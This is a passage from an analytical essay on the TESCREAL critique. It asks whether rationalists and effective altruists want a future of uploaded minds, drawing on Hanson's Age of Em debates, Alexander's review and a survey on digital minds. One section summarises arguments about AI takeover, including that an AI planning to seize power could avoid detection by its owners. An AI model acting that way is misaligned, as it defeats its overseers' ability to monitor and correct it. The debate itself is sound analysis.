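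Hanson's position is weak grounds for treating him as a representative of longtermists. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute and Beckstead, when Torres wrote, ran the FTX Foundation, so their beliefs could shape what an organization did. Nothing in Hanson's biography suggests comparable authority over longtermists. Torres has since chosen other people to represent the movement. *The Media Is Failing Us* opens with complaints that journalists keep giving a platform to members such as Bostrom, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon and Nate Soares.

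On funding, the answer depends on which of Hanson's projects a critic has in mind.

| Hanson's work | Who paid for it | Use in the Salon article |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter on refuges | The Center for Study of Public Choice and the Mercatus Center | Quoted at length |
| Research for *The Age of Em* | No dedicated funder; he used his time as a tenured professor | Not mentioned |
| Study of AI as ordinary software | Open Philanthropy | Grant mentioned |

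Open Philanthropy, the only effective altruist funder in the table, did not fund the refuges chapter that Torres quotes. Both of that chapter's funders are at George Mason University and have no special connection to longtermism.

Hanson does better on citations, though mostly for other work. In 2015 he reported 2,720 citations on Google Scholar, divided about equally between economics and computer science. *If Uploads Come First* accounted for 43 of them, compared with 293 for a paper on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Readers can't tell from these totals who cited him or whether they agreed with him. His standing among longtermists is easier to see in what they wrote. For example, several writers on extinction risk cite his chapter on refuges for the general idea that a small refuge could save humanity, which they can accept without accepting his suggestion to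 put hunter-gatherers in it.

None of the Hanson passages in the Salon article concerns ems. Other critics may have used *The Age of Em* against rationalists or effective altruists, and material for doing so is easy to find. The EA Forum's entry on Hanson links to seven related topics, including "digital person" and "whole brain emulation", and Open Philanthropy praises the book on the grant page that Torres links to. A critic could cite both to show that effective altruists took the em economy seriously as a possible future, but neither would show that they wanted it or even expected it.

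## What Hanson says about ems and how rationalists and effective altruists answered

Hanson usually presents the em economy as a forecast, but when pressed he has said it would be better than a future without any AI. Scott Alexander, the best-known rationalist to review *The Age of Em*, admired the book but feared the world it describes and doubted that such a world would ever exist.

### Forecast or advocacy?

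Hanson told an MIT interviewer, Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that he was "not advocating for this world" and was trying only to describe a likely scenario. He suggested that people have assets or insurance to live on once they can't earn wages, and that they consider teaching their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilization. He also wanted us to be ready to loosen regulations quickly so that ems could develop nearby. Only this last suggestion would help ems develop, while the others would make sense even to someone who dreaded them.

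Hanson doesn't claim much certainty either. Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex quotes his estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. One assumption is that there will be little regulation or global coordination. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch pointed out that assuming such a future is different from advocating it. Hanson called the assumption a simplification of the kind theorists usually make, and compared the practice to looking for your keys under the lamppost.

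In a passage that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson says *The Age of Em* breaks a taboo by assuming that society will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many people find lamentable, such as humans losing the ability to earn wages. He says people normally discuss such failures only to scare others into preventing them.

In the chapter of *The Age of Em* called *Choices*, Hanson asks whether the em world is good or bad and whether we would want to encourage it. He cites a study in which people judging possible futures for 2050 cared mostly about how warm and moral future people would be, and much less about their wealth, pleasure or freedom. He also notes that some readers care mainly about the very distant future and would judge the em era by its influence on later ages. That influence is what matters most to a longtermist, but Hanson calls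 the topic beyond the scope of the book.

Elsewhere Hanson's book is less neutral. The publisher's description ends with "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Hanson advises readers tempted to fight the em future to look at it first from its residents' point of view, though he grants that people who reject it may be staying true to their core values. He also reminds readers who find subsistence wages scary that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived on the equivalent.

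Caplan did not find this comforting. In a list of ten criticisms on Econlib, he asked whether middle-class American parents would feel better about their child earning a subsistence wage if they heard that almost every animal had faced the same fate. Hanson replied that calling something "worth remembering" isn't the same as saying "don't worry", and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the age of em. In another Econlib post, Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, meaning that Hanson makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one whenever someone challenges it.

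Caplan is partly right, because the passages he quotes on wages and the quality of em life give readers reasons to be less alarmed. But Hanson doesn't hide the uglier parts of the scenario. He told Fitch that the em economy would soon need young people because they adapt faster. He imagined its representatives asking parents for permission to destructively scan their most promising children, and agreed that this had "great potential for ethical conflict".

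### Three questions from Caplan

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson objected that he had presented himself as an expert on facts, not values, but he answered, taking the scale to measure the value of the entire future, from the worst case to the best.

| What Caplan asked about | How Hanson interpreted it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
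| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| The age of em as Hanson describes it | We reach the em stage and have a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The age of em, ending in human extinction within a year | Biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

On this scale, reaching the em stage gains 3 points, and the extinction of biological humans a year later loses only 0.1. Hanson must be assuming that ems or their successors would survive without us, because otherwise the third future would end almost as soon as it began.

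On Econlib, Caplan accused Hanson of treating imminent human extinction as a minor downside of progress, and said that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. He was sure that in practice Hanson would be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knew. Hanson replied in the comments that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is "a HUGE harm" if the future as a whole is hugely valuable. He also thought Caplan's horror made sense only to people who believe minds must be made of particular kinds of atoms to matter.

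Hanson's reply is fair, since a small fraction of an enormous quantity can still be enormous, but his ratings also imply that ems followed by human extinction would be much better than a long human future without AI. This resembles the trade-off that Yudkowsky said he would "ultimately" make, except that Hanson doesn't limit it to cases where there is no other way to get good successors. In Torres's terms, Hanson thinks terminal extinction is bad but final extinction is far worse. His ratings are very strong evidence for critics who want to show that he considers our species replaceable.

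The ratings are weaker evidence that Hanson wants an em economy for its own sake. He explains the 5 by saying that civilization would have a decent chance of continuing. Much of the value may therefore lie in whatever comes after the ems.

Biological humans might not survive the em era. Hanson hopes that ems would leave them alone for the same reasons we don't kill retirees and take their savings, since doing so would upset the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Caplan objected that ems live through many generations in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That requires about 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 0.39. An em at the typical speed experiences a thousand years in one human year, or about 40 generations of 25 years, which would lower the figure to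 18%, still a high risk for a single year. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantees, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era.

### Alexander's fear of an economy without beneficiaries

Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was among the most popular in the rationalist community. In his 2016 review, he highly recommended the book and wrote that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else he had read.

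He also accepted that ems might be happy. In one example, an em takes a vacation every day and an employer makes a thousand copies of it every morning. The copies work for twenty-four hours and then end. Each remembers a life of constant vacation and works cheerfully, although 99.9% of the company's ems are on the job at any moment. Alexander conceded that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. But he pointed out that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has ample food and full employment. He argued that we have values beyond material security and can defend them even if we admit they are provincial and arbitrary.

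Alexander's worst fear was what might come next, which he called the Ascended Economy and based on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms, because each change is profitable. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could keep growing and even spread to other planets, with nobody left to benefit from it.

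Alexander thinks the em economy would be an early stage of this process. Its workers still have human minds, but they have lost their bodies and the ordinary way of having children, and competition could take away much more. Hanson expects that engineers could make minor changes to an em's mind, and Alexander points out that these could include the equivalent of permanent stimulants, without the physical side effects. An employer might also control the reward center of an em's brain, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. If 99% of people found this horrifying, companies could copy the 1% who accepted it. He sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and the Ascended Economy, and isn't sure what it would mean for these ems to be conscious.

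He does not call this the worst possible outcome. If the workers had no conscious thoughts, or were permanently content, the economy might be morally neutral, while biological humans lived off their investments in enclaves like those of the Amish. Alexander thinks that would be slightly worse than a "Friendly AI" scenario, in which a superintelligence is on our side, but "much better than we have any right to expect". This ranking gives some support to critics who think rationalists hope for a future shaped by superintelligence, and it shows that at least one prominent rationalist prefers such a future to Hanson's economy.

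Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Torres later named as a member of the movement, was gloomier in a comment on the review. He predicted that real superintelligence would arrive after about two years of ems. He thought the ems' speed would make safety work easier for them, but they would also compete fiercely, and some would have altered minds with weird, unethical values.

### Would competition make ems less human?

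In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that Alexander accepted nearly everything in the book about how an em world would work. They disagreed about how likely and how valuable that world would be, two subjects on which Hanson claims less expertise. He teased that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, was exactly the sort of worker people would want to copy in an em economy.

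Hanson mainly argued that human habits are useful. Breaks make people more productive, however motivated they are. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form relationships, which also matter at work. An employer who removed these habits would probably get a worse worker.

This is a good answer to the idea that companies would want mindless ems from the start, but it is less convincing over a longer period. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that companies would take any em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, so one slightly improved em and its copies could take over a whole industry. Researchers would then have a strong incentive to keep looking for parts of the mind that workers could do without. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era. He said he wasn't offering long-term assurances and that it was reasonable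 to worry about what we would lose.

Caplan was similarly pessimistic, but for different reasons. He expected companies to copy the most docile, "robot-like" people and treat the copies as slaves, because most humans wouldn't regard ems as human and the law therefore wouldn't protect them. Hanson had argued that threats of pain rarely make people better at complex jobs. Caplan replied that the research Hanson relied on covers workers who are free to quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution.

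In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers aren't especially productive today. He added that because the first scans would be destructive, the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be killed against their will. Caplan had estimated on Econlib that if he was right about slavery, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan judged them 80% wrong, while Hanson calculated 63% from the same list of errors.

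The argument about slavery affects how we judge Hanson's values as well as his forecast. His fairly favorable view of the em world assumes that most ems would not be slaves. If Caplan is right, a person could share all of Hanson's values and still dread the em economy.

Other readers from neighboring circles also had reservations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a review that recommended the book but insisted that we must decide whether to help create the future or "stand idly by". A podcaster who covers the singularity liked Hanson personally but called the scenario dangerous and hoped it was far from reality.

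### Ems or AI first?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the order of events in late 2008, on the blog they then shared. Hanson extrapolated from the two great accelerations in economic growth, which came with farming and industry, and thought cheap ems might well cause the next. He expected the gains to spread through the world economy, because innovations usually come in many small pieces that firms buy, sell and copy.

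Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to arrive before ems. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would get better at doing so, and that a single project might therefore overtake the rest of the world before anyone could react. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans transformed the planet, which suggests that modest changes in design can have huge effects. Even if ems arrived first, he did not expect them to settle into a lasting economy, because very fast emulated researchers could work on improving minds, including their own. His main concern was what goals the first self-improving AI would have.

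In 2016 Hanson was still unimpressed by the idea of a sudden local "intelligence explosion", which *The Age of Em* says looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander found it odd that this was the only idea Hanson dismissed as too weird, in a book that discusses the love lives of uploaded people in millimeter-high robot bodies.

Alexander also criticized Hanson's dates. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human-level ability. Alexander reports that Hanson concluded human-level AI would take at least 400 years, but the figures imply 200 to 400 years in total, which fits Hanson's usual estimate. Either way, Alexander complained, Hanson was setting aside formal surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. Yet he was relying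 on a few enthusiastic futurists who weren't neuroscientists for the claim that ems might take only about a century.

He added that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. The Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings, and in 2016, researchers trying to simulate a tiny worm were still reluctant to claim that their simulation behaved like a real one.

Alexander's side of this argument has held up better. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Hanson's wage forecast requires ems to arrive before such AI, which someone with Alexander's timeline can hardly expect or plan for.

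### Karnofsky on digital people

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, discussed the subject in 2021 in a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. The most relevant is *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. Karnofsky's digital people have the main abilities of ems but needn't come from scanned brains, and he thought advanced AI might make them possible. Unlike Hanson's scenario, his could therefore still happen if advanced AI comes first.

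Karnofsky thought such a world could be very good or very bad. Digital people could live without disease or material poverty, and they could learn how best to live by trying different choices with copies of themselves. But whoever controlled the computers could abuse digital people who had no legal rights. A ruler might design a virtual society so that nobody could remove him from power, and it might stay that way for an extremely long time.

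Wages play little part in Karnofsky's essays. He mainly wanted to show that the future could soon become radically unfamiliar, and that people alive now might influence how it turned out. Critics can fairly cite the essays as evidence that one of the most powerful people in effective altruism took a digital future seriously and could imagine a wonderful one, but not as a plan to bring it about regardless of the risks.

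### What surveys can tell us

A handful of authors can't show what thousands of rationalists and effective altruists want. Both communities survey their members, but no survey seems to have included a question about whether either community wants or expects an em economy. LessWrong's surveys have covered cryonics and the likely date of the singularity. In the effective altruism survey, people rate causes such as global poverty and risks from AI, but someone who gives AI risk a high priority may do so to protect biological humans.

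*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It reports a survey, conducted in February and March 2025, of 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad did not sort respondents by movement. They recruited partly through AI safety organizations and groups that study digital minds, and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important.

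The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, which would include a conscious em. The table gives median answers.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |
| Could a brain simulation have experiences, in principle? | 88% |
| Could a machine learning system? | 70% |
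| Will the first digital mind be a machine learning system? | 50% |
| Will it be a brain simulation? | 15% |
| Will there never be one? | 20% |

The respondents therefore thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but didn't expect them to come first. Some mentioned the disappointing record of large brain simulation projects and the much greater investment in machine learning. Even the 15% is too high as an estimate for Hanson's scenario, because it includes simulations of animal brains.

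Another result is worse for Hanson's em economy, which requires ems to arrive before AGI. Of the experts surveyed, 89% thought it unlikely that digital minds would arrive before AGI. If ems would be conscious, as most respondents thought possible, these experts would also consider Hanson's scenario unlikely. However, Caviola and Saad suggest that some of the answers may reflect short AGI timelines more than any firm view about which would come first.

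The survey provides less evidence about what people want. In one question, respondents rated how good or bad the lives of digital minds would be on balance ten years after the first one appeared, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median of the 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and about 20% of respondents expected a negative balance. Some thought that happier digital minds would be more productive, which is close to Hanson's view. Others worried about monotonous work, neglect and abuse. But respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system, so they weren't rating the lives of ems.

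Caviola and Saad also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Views were mixed but leaned slightly towards good, so even a group that probably overrepresents people who think digital minds matter was in no hurry to create them. No section of the survey is about an em economy.

### Hanson's doubts about AI catastrophe

Hanson disagrees with most AI safety advocates about the danger itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that it was too early to invest heavily in AI safety. He didn't expect progress to be "lumpy" enough to take the world by surprise, and he had made the same objection to Yudkowsky in 2008.

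Hanson restated his doubts in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI risk a mainstream subject. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay Panickssery shared on the EA Forum, he argues that Yudkowsky's scenario needs several unlikely things to happen together. One project must make a very large advance that improves its AI's abilities across the board, and keep it secret for a long time. The AI must also turn into an agent with radically different values without its owners noticing, even though they test and monitor it heavily. Hanson opposed a moratorium on AI, whereas Yudkowsky called for an international ban that same year.

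Rationalists answered this argument too. A commenter on LessWrong's *Why Not Wait on AI Risk* complained that Hanson argues for safety without engaging with other people's arguments for danger. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, doesn't expect AI progress to come in a few large jumps but still worries that AIs could seize power. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether companies would reliably notice a problem. Software is full of bugs, and companies mostly fix those that measurably cost them money, and an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to reduce its owner's revenue beforehand.

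These objections seem strong against the claim that owners would notice. Hanson is more convincing when he says that a sudden leap by one secretive project would be historically unusual, but as the commenter pointed out, not everyone who fears AI expects such a leap.

Outside the movement, Hanson became a standard opponent of Yudkowsky. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania introduced him as an answer to Yudkowsky's predictions of doom. Hanson's list of media appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes an August 2023 article headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". The headline reflects his view that we should think of AIs as our descendants and accept that their values will differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

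Hanson is also skeptical of the caution that many longtermists recommend. Ord proposes a "long reflection", after which people might impose constraints on an age of em. In a comment on the EA Forum, Hanson wrote that he was not very confident such constraints would improve that age or later ones. He worries less than most AI safety advocates about the arrival of new kinds of minds and what they would do with the world.

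### Where each author stands

| Author | Text and date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | *The Age of Em*, 2016 | Forecasts an em economy, conditionally; often defends it |
| Hanson | Answers to Caplan, June 2016 | Rates a future with ems above one without AI |
| Hanson | *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, 2023 | Forecasts that sudden AI catastrophe is unlikely; recommends against a moratorium |
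| Yudkowsky | Debate with Hanson, 2008 | Forecasts self-improving AI before ems; warns about its goals |
| Caplan | Posts on Econlib, 2016 | Forecasts docile, enslaved ems; hopes for the age of em but thinks it astronomically unlikely |
| Alexander | Review of *The Age of Em*, 2016 | Warns about where an em economy could lead; forecasts AI first |
| Kokotajlo | Comment on Alexander's review, 2016 | Warns about superintelligence built by competing ems |
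| Karnofsky | *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, 2021 | Undecided; thinks digital people could make the world very good or very bad |
| Caviola and Saad's respondents | *Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025 | Forecast machine learning minds before brain simulations; divided on whether digital lives will be good |

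## How individual texts become a shared goal

The critics quote perhaps twenty people, but their conclusion is about movements with thousands of members. Getting from one to the other takes an argument about groups. Neither Gebru nor Torres sets it out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Influential members of the seven movements want a digital future.
2. The movements share founders, members, money and ideas.
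3. A digital future is therefore a goal of the whole bundle.
4. Safe AGI would make that future more likely, so people who work on AI safety are working towards it.

The opening premise is true of some people, since Goertzel and Yudkowsky hope for a digital future and Bostrom recommends one in places. Several other quotations, though, are forecasts or descriptions of possibilities. The rest of the argument is harder to support because it infers what other people want from what these people want.

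### Shared founders, members and money

In Truthdig, Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders. Each grew out of earlier ones, often with the same people involved, and their communities have always overlapped considerably. Extropianism is mostly defunct, but Torres keeps it in the acronym because it passed on values such as "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation".

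Torres gives more of the history in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, a later essay for people who dislike the term. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel at his Singularity Institute. Goertzel got the term "AGI" from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. Before co-founding effective altruism, Toby Ord wrote a defense of transhumanism with Bostrom.

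The funding overlaps too. The Truthdig essay points out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, an interview with Robinson, Torres says that effective altruism had $46.1 billion in committed funding before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

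These ties are good evidence of influence. The story of the race to AGI would be hard to tell without most of these people, and Torres challenges skeptics to tell it without all seven ideologies. But people can be essential to a field's history even if nobody shares their aims any more, as alchemists who tried to make gold are to the history of chemistry. To show that a particular goal spread along with the money and ideas, the critics would need further evidence, such as a survey of members, statements of purpose from the movements' main organizations, or a pattern of grants for creating digital people.

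Torres also treats the movements as one bundle because they have links to eugenics, many members believe they are literally saving the world, and together they have enormous influence. All of that could be true of people who expected humans to stay biological.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Whether the bundle has a shared goal also depends on who belongs to it. The Truthdig essay defines a TESCREAList in two ways. Near the beginning, Torres defines one as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle", and much later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", giving Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried as examples.

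The stricter definition requires a person to endorse most of the seven ideologies, which means at least four. The looser one requires only links to two, and a link might be a job, a grant or a past membership. Taken literally, the looser definition even covers Torres, who took part in the movement for about a decade.

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres adds that a TESCREAList must hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. Torres says that Gebru may interpret the term differently.

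Maya, a hypothetical researcher, tests AI models for dangerous behavior because she fears that a future system will kill her children. She gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists, and she regularly attends LessWrong meetups. She does not want to upload her mind, and she hopes that people in a thousand years will still have bodies much like ours.

| Definition of a TESCREAList | Is Maya one? |
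|---|---|
| Endorses most or all of the bundle | No. She accepts effective altruism and perhaps rationalism, but that is only two of seven |
| Has links to more than one of the ideologies | Yes, through her donations and her meetups |
| Believes we ought to create posthumans | No |

Torres says posthumans can be biological. So if Maya still rejected uploading but thought we should use medicine to turn ourselves into an immortal new species, she would meet the requirement in the later essay without wanting a digital future.

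With the looser definition, the critics can truthfully say that a great many AI safety researchers are TESCREALists, but this reveals very little about what those researchers want. The later requirement counts only people who want posthumans. Torres writes in the same essay that "all TESCREALists share more or less the exact same vision of the future", namely a posthuman paradise among the stars, reached by building superintelligence. Under the later requirement, much of this claim is true by definition, so it can't show how many AI safety advocates share the vision. Torres says that some effective altruists would not count as TESCREALists.

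The argument fails if critics use the loose definition to decide who is a TESCREAList and the strict one to decide what TESCREALists want. Maya would then count as a TESCREAList because of her meetups, and be assumed to want a posthuman paradise because everyone who meets the strict definition does.

The shared vision isn't necessarily digital either. Torres illustrates the vision with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley, whose guests are based on real people. Most of them look forward to digital minds, but one guest, Peter, wants an immortal biological body, and another, Jeffrey, thinks humans who don't want to change should be free to live in peace.

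### How common the beliefs are

If membership depends on belief, the critics need to know how many people hold the belief. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't use the word because the idea seems too obvious to mention, just as Torres has never publicly announced a belief that the Earth is round. A LessWrong commenter on the essay guessed that 5–10% of adults in Silicon Valley, and less than 20% of tech employees, are transhumanists in Torres's sense. Neither gives data.

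Torres was more tentative in an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town*. Sirius guessed that most owners and programmers in Silicon Valley would be transhumanists but would not care about trillions of future people. Torres agreed with Sirius about how widespread the beliefs were, and added that many of these people wouldn't even call themselves transhumanists. But Torres had a "strong suspicion" that they would support re-engineering the human body and colonizing space.

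In the later essay, Torres also reasons that a transhumanist probably believes in the Singularity, that someone who believes in the Singularity probably thinks digital posthumans should colonize the universe, and that someone who thinks so probably wants to use superintelligent AI to bring it about. Each inference is plausible, but the uncertainty compounds. If "probably" means 80% each time, about 51% of transhumanists hold all three further beliefs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If it means 70%, the figure is about 34%. The chain also starts with transhumanists, so it doesn't apply to Maya.

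### The most influential members

Torres can answer that powerful members matter more than typical ones. In the Truthdig essay, Torres concedes that "not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views found in the community", but adds that the most influential figures often champion those views, and names Bostrom, Musk, Yudkowsky and MacAskill. Torres also told Sirius that the term is supposed to "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements, aspects Torres thinks have become the most influential.

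In the interview with Robinson, Torres also concedes that a number of longtermists do give money to relieve global poverty, but worries that longtermism itself implies that present suffering matters only insofar as relieving it improves the far future. Someone who took the theory more seriously than its current followers do might therefore neglect the poor or even justify violence.

It is reasonable to judge a movement partly by its leaders. An oil company can be trying to open a new field even if most of its employees don't care whether it succeeds, because the board sets the plan and they carry it out. Effective altruism's large funders can direct work in a similar way. But nobody can set a goal for everyone who reads LessWrong, and a safety researcher at a university may never have taken a grant from any of the people Torres names.

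The critics have to show that even the leaders use their influence to bring about a digital future. Torres's examples of radical views in the Truthdig essay are mixed evidence of this. One is MacAskill's passage about AI workers, which was more tentative than Torres's paraphrase. Another is MacAskill's suggestion that the destruction of wild nature might be "a good thing" because so many wild animals suffer. Many people will find that suggestion appalling, but it isn't about digital people.

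The First Monday paper seems to make a more limited claim. According to Globaia, the paper is about the ideologies that drive the race to AGI, and many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. Someone who has never heard of an ideology might still help achieve its aims, but it would be misleading to say they share those aims.

### Assumptions and beliefs

Brennan accepts that TESCREALism can be a useful concept. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything about AI, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do a lot to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars". Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and in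 the right to criticize leaders, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to understand what the parties were arguing about.

Brennan complains that Torres rarely distinguishes the premises of a conversation from the beliefs of the people in it. An effective altruist can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan adds that many people in tech, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies.

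The distinction seems right, and it matters for people like Maya, who can argue with a colleague about whether an AI would seize power without having any view about colonizing space. But Brennan's own list gives the critics some support. The first three assumptions are about what is true or likely, while the last includes the word "should", so it is at least partly a goal. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both accept it, two of the most prominent people in the debate share a goal, though not a specifically digital one.

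In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres imagines the seven ideologies on a wall map. Up close, they occupy different places, but from across the room they seem to merge. Torres says people who insist on the differences are showing the "narcissism of small differences", and compares Yudkowsky with the accelerationist Gil Verdon, who wants to build superintelligence as soon as possible. According to Torres, both hope that posthumans will colonize the universe. The only really significant difference, Torres says, is that Yudkowsky wants the AI to adopt our values so that people like him can survive, whereas Verdon doesn't mind if it replaces us.

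This difference will seem important to most readers because it could determine whether they and their families are killed. It is also the main subject of AI safety research. Two people can disagree about it even if they have nearly the same hopes for the distant future.

### The charge of conspiracy thinking

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, attack the TESCREAL concept from the left in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They also discussed problems with the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism", and a possible alternative on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

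Hughes is both a transhumanist and a democratic socialist, which is a problem for anyone who treats transhumanism as a single political project. Sirius found similar politics at the transhumanist organization Humanity+ around 2007, when it wanted a magazine. Sirius warned the organizers, "I'm a leftist with a libertarian streak." One replied that he was too, and another wasn't sure about the libertarian streak. Torres readily agreed that transhumanists vary, but said that Hughes's influence was minor compared with Bostrom's. That is probably true and a fair reason to write more about Bostrom, but it doesn't mean Hughes shares Bostrom's goals.

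The charge of conspiracy thinking fits some of Torres's remarks better than it fits the critics' evidence. A conspiracy theory normally involves secret coordination, but the critics mostly cite public evidence, including books, podcasts and job histories, and the image of suburban sprawl suggests growth that nobody planned. Torres, however, told Robinson that longtermists had been working "somewhat behind the scenes to infiltrate the governments", and told Sirius that longtermists try not to mention their actual goals publicly because some of the ideas would be bad PR.

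Brennan responds that all social movements advise governments, raise money and learn how to talk to journalists. Claims about hidden goals also make the argument harder to test, because a critic can treat an AI safety advocate's talk of digital people as evidence of the shared goal and her silence about them as discretion. Yudkowsky and Soares were open on their website about hopes that they barely mentioned in their book, so the suspicion is sometimes partly justified. But critics need evidence about the particular person, as Torres offered for Yudkowsky and Soares.

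*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by an effective altruist, objects more broadly that the method could discredit anything, because you can always group something you dislike with several bad things and connect them with loose threads, as on a "conspiracy board". This is a little unfair to Torres, because the links Torres cites include jobs, investments and co-written papers. The blogger also doesn't know what roughly half of the seven ideologies are, and says the same of most effective altruists they know. This is more damaging, even though it is only one person's impression, because people can't be pursuing the goals of cosmism on purpose if they don't know what cosmism is.

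*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the critics' own method against them. It traces their language about millenarianism, the expectation of a coming paradise, to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. This has the same weakness as arguing from the history of the seven movements, since the origin of the critics' vocabulary doesn't determine whether they are right.

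### Does AI safety depend on digital people?

Even if a digital future were a goal of the bundle, the critics would still need to connect it to AI safety work. Torres makes that connection through longtermists' hopes for enormous numbers of future people. Torres's reference entry *TESCREAL* describes a similar reason for wanting controllable AGI: utopia is probably impossible without it.

Work can help bring about a future without being done for that purpose. If Maya helps prevent an AI from killing everyone, she makes every future with people in it more likely, including those with Bostrom's planet-sized computers and those with the friendly green communities that Torres has described. The critics need to know why she does the work before they can say that she shares the goal.

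Some prominent people do appeal to the far future. Bostrom's calculation of 10^52 lives is explicitly about digital lives. Altman, who runs an AI company but has also spoken about the importance of AGI safety, has said that "galaxies are indeed at risk". Yudkowsky talked about reaching the stars after a nuclear war when he was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky cares more about the trillions who might never be born than about people alive today. But neither Altman nor Yudkowsky mentions digital people in these remarks.

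Brennan argues that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into" concern about AI. People who worry about AI generally expect advanced AI well before 2100, and Brennan says no significant number of them have reorganized their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting potential digital minds. In Brennan's view, whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might drive us extinct in 30 years.

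A rough calculation shows when Brennan is right. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars of AI safety work would avert 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, which they put at 0.1%. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, that would save 80,000 expected lives, or 0.008 for every $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Expected lives saved per $100 of AI safety work | Compared with bednets |
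|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | About a third as good |
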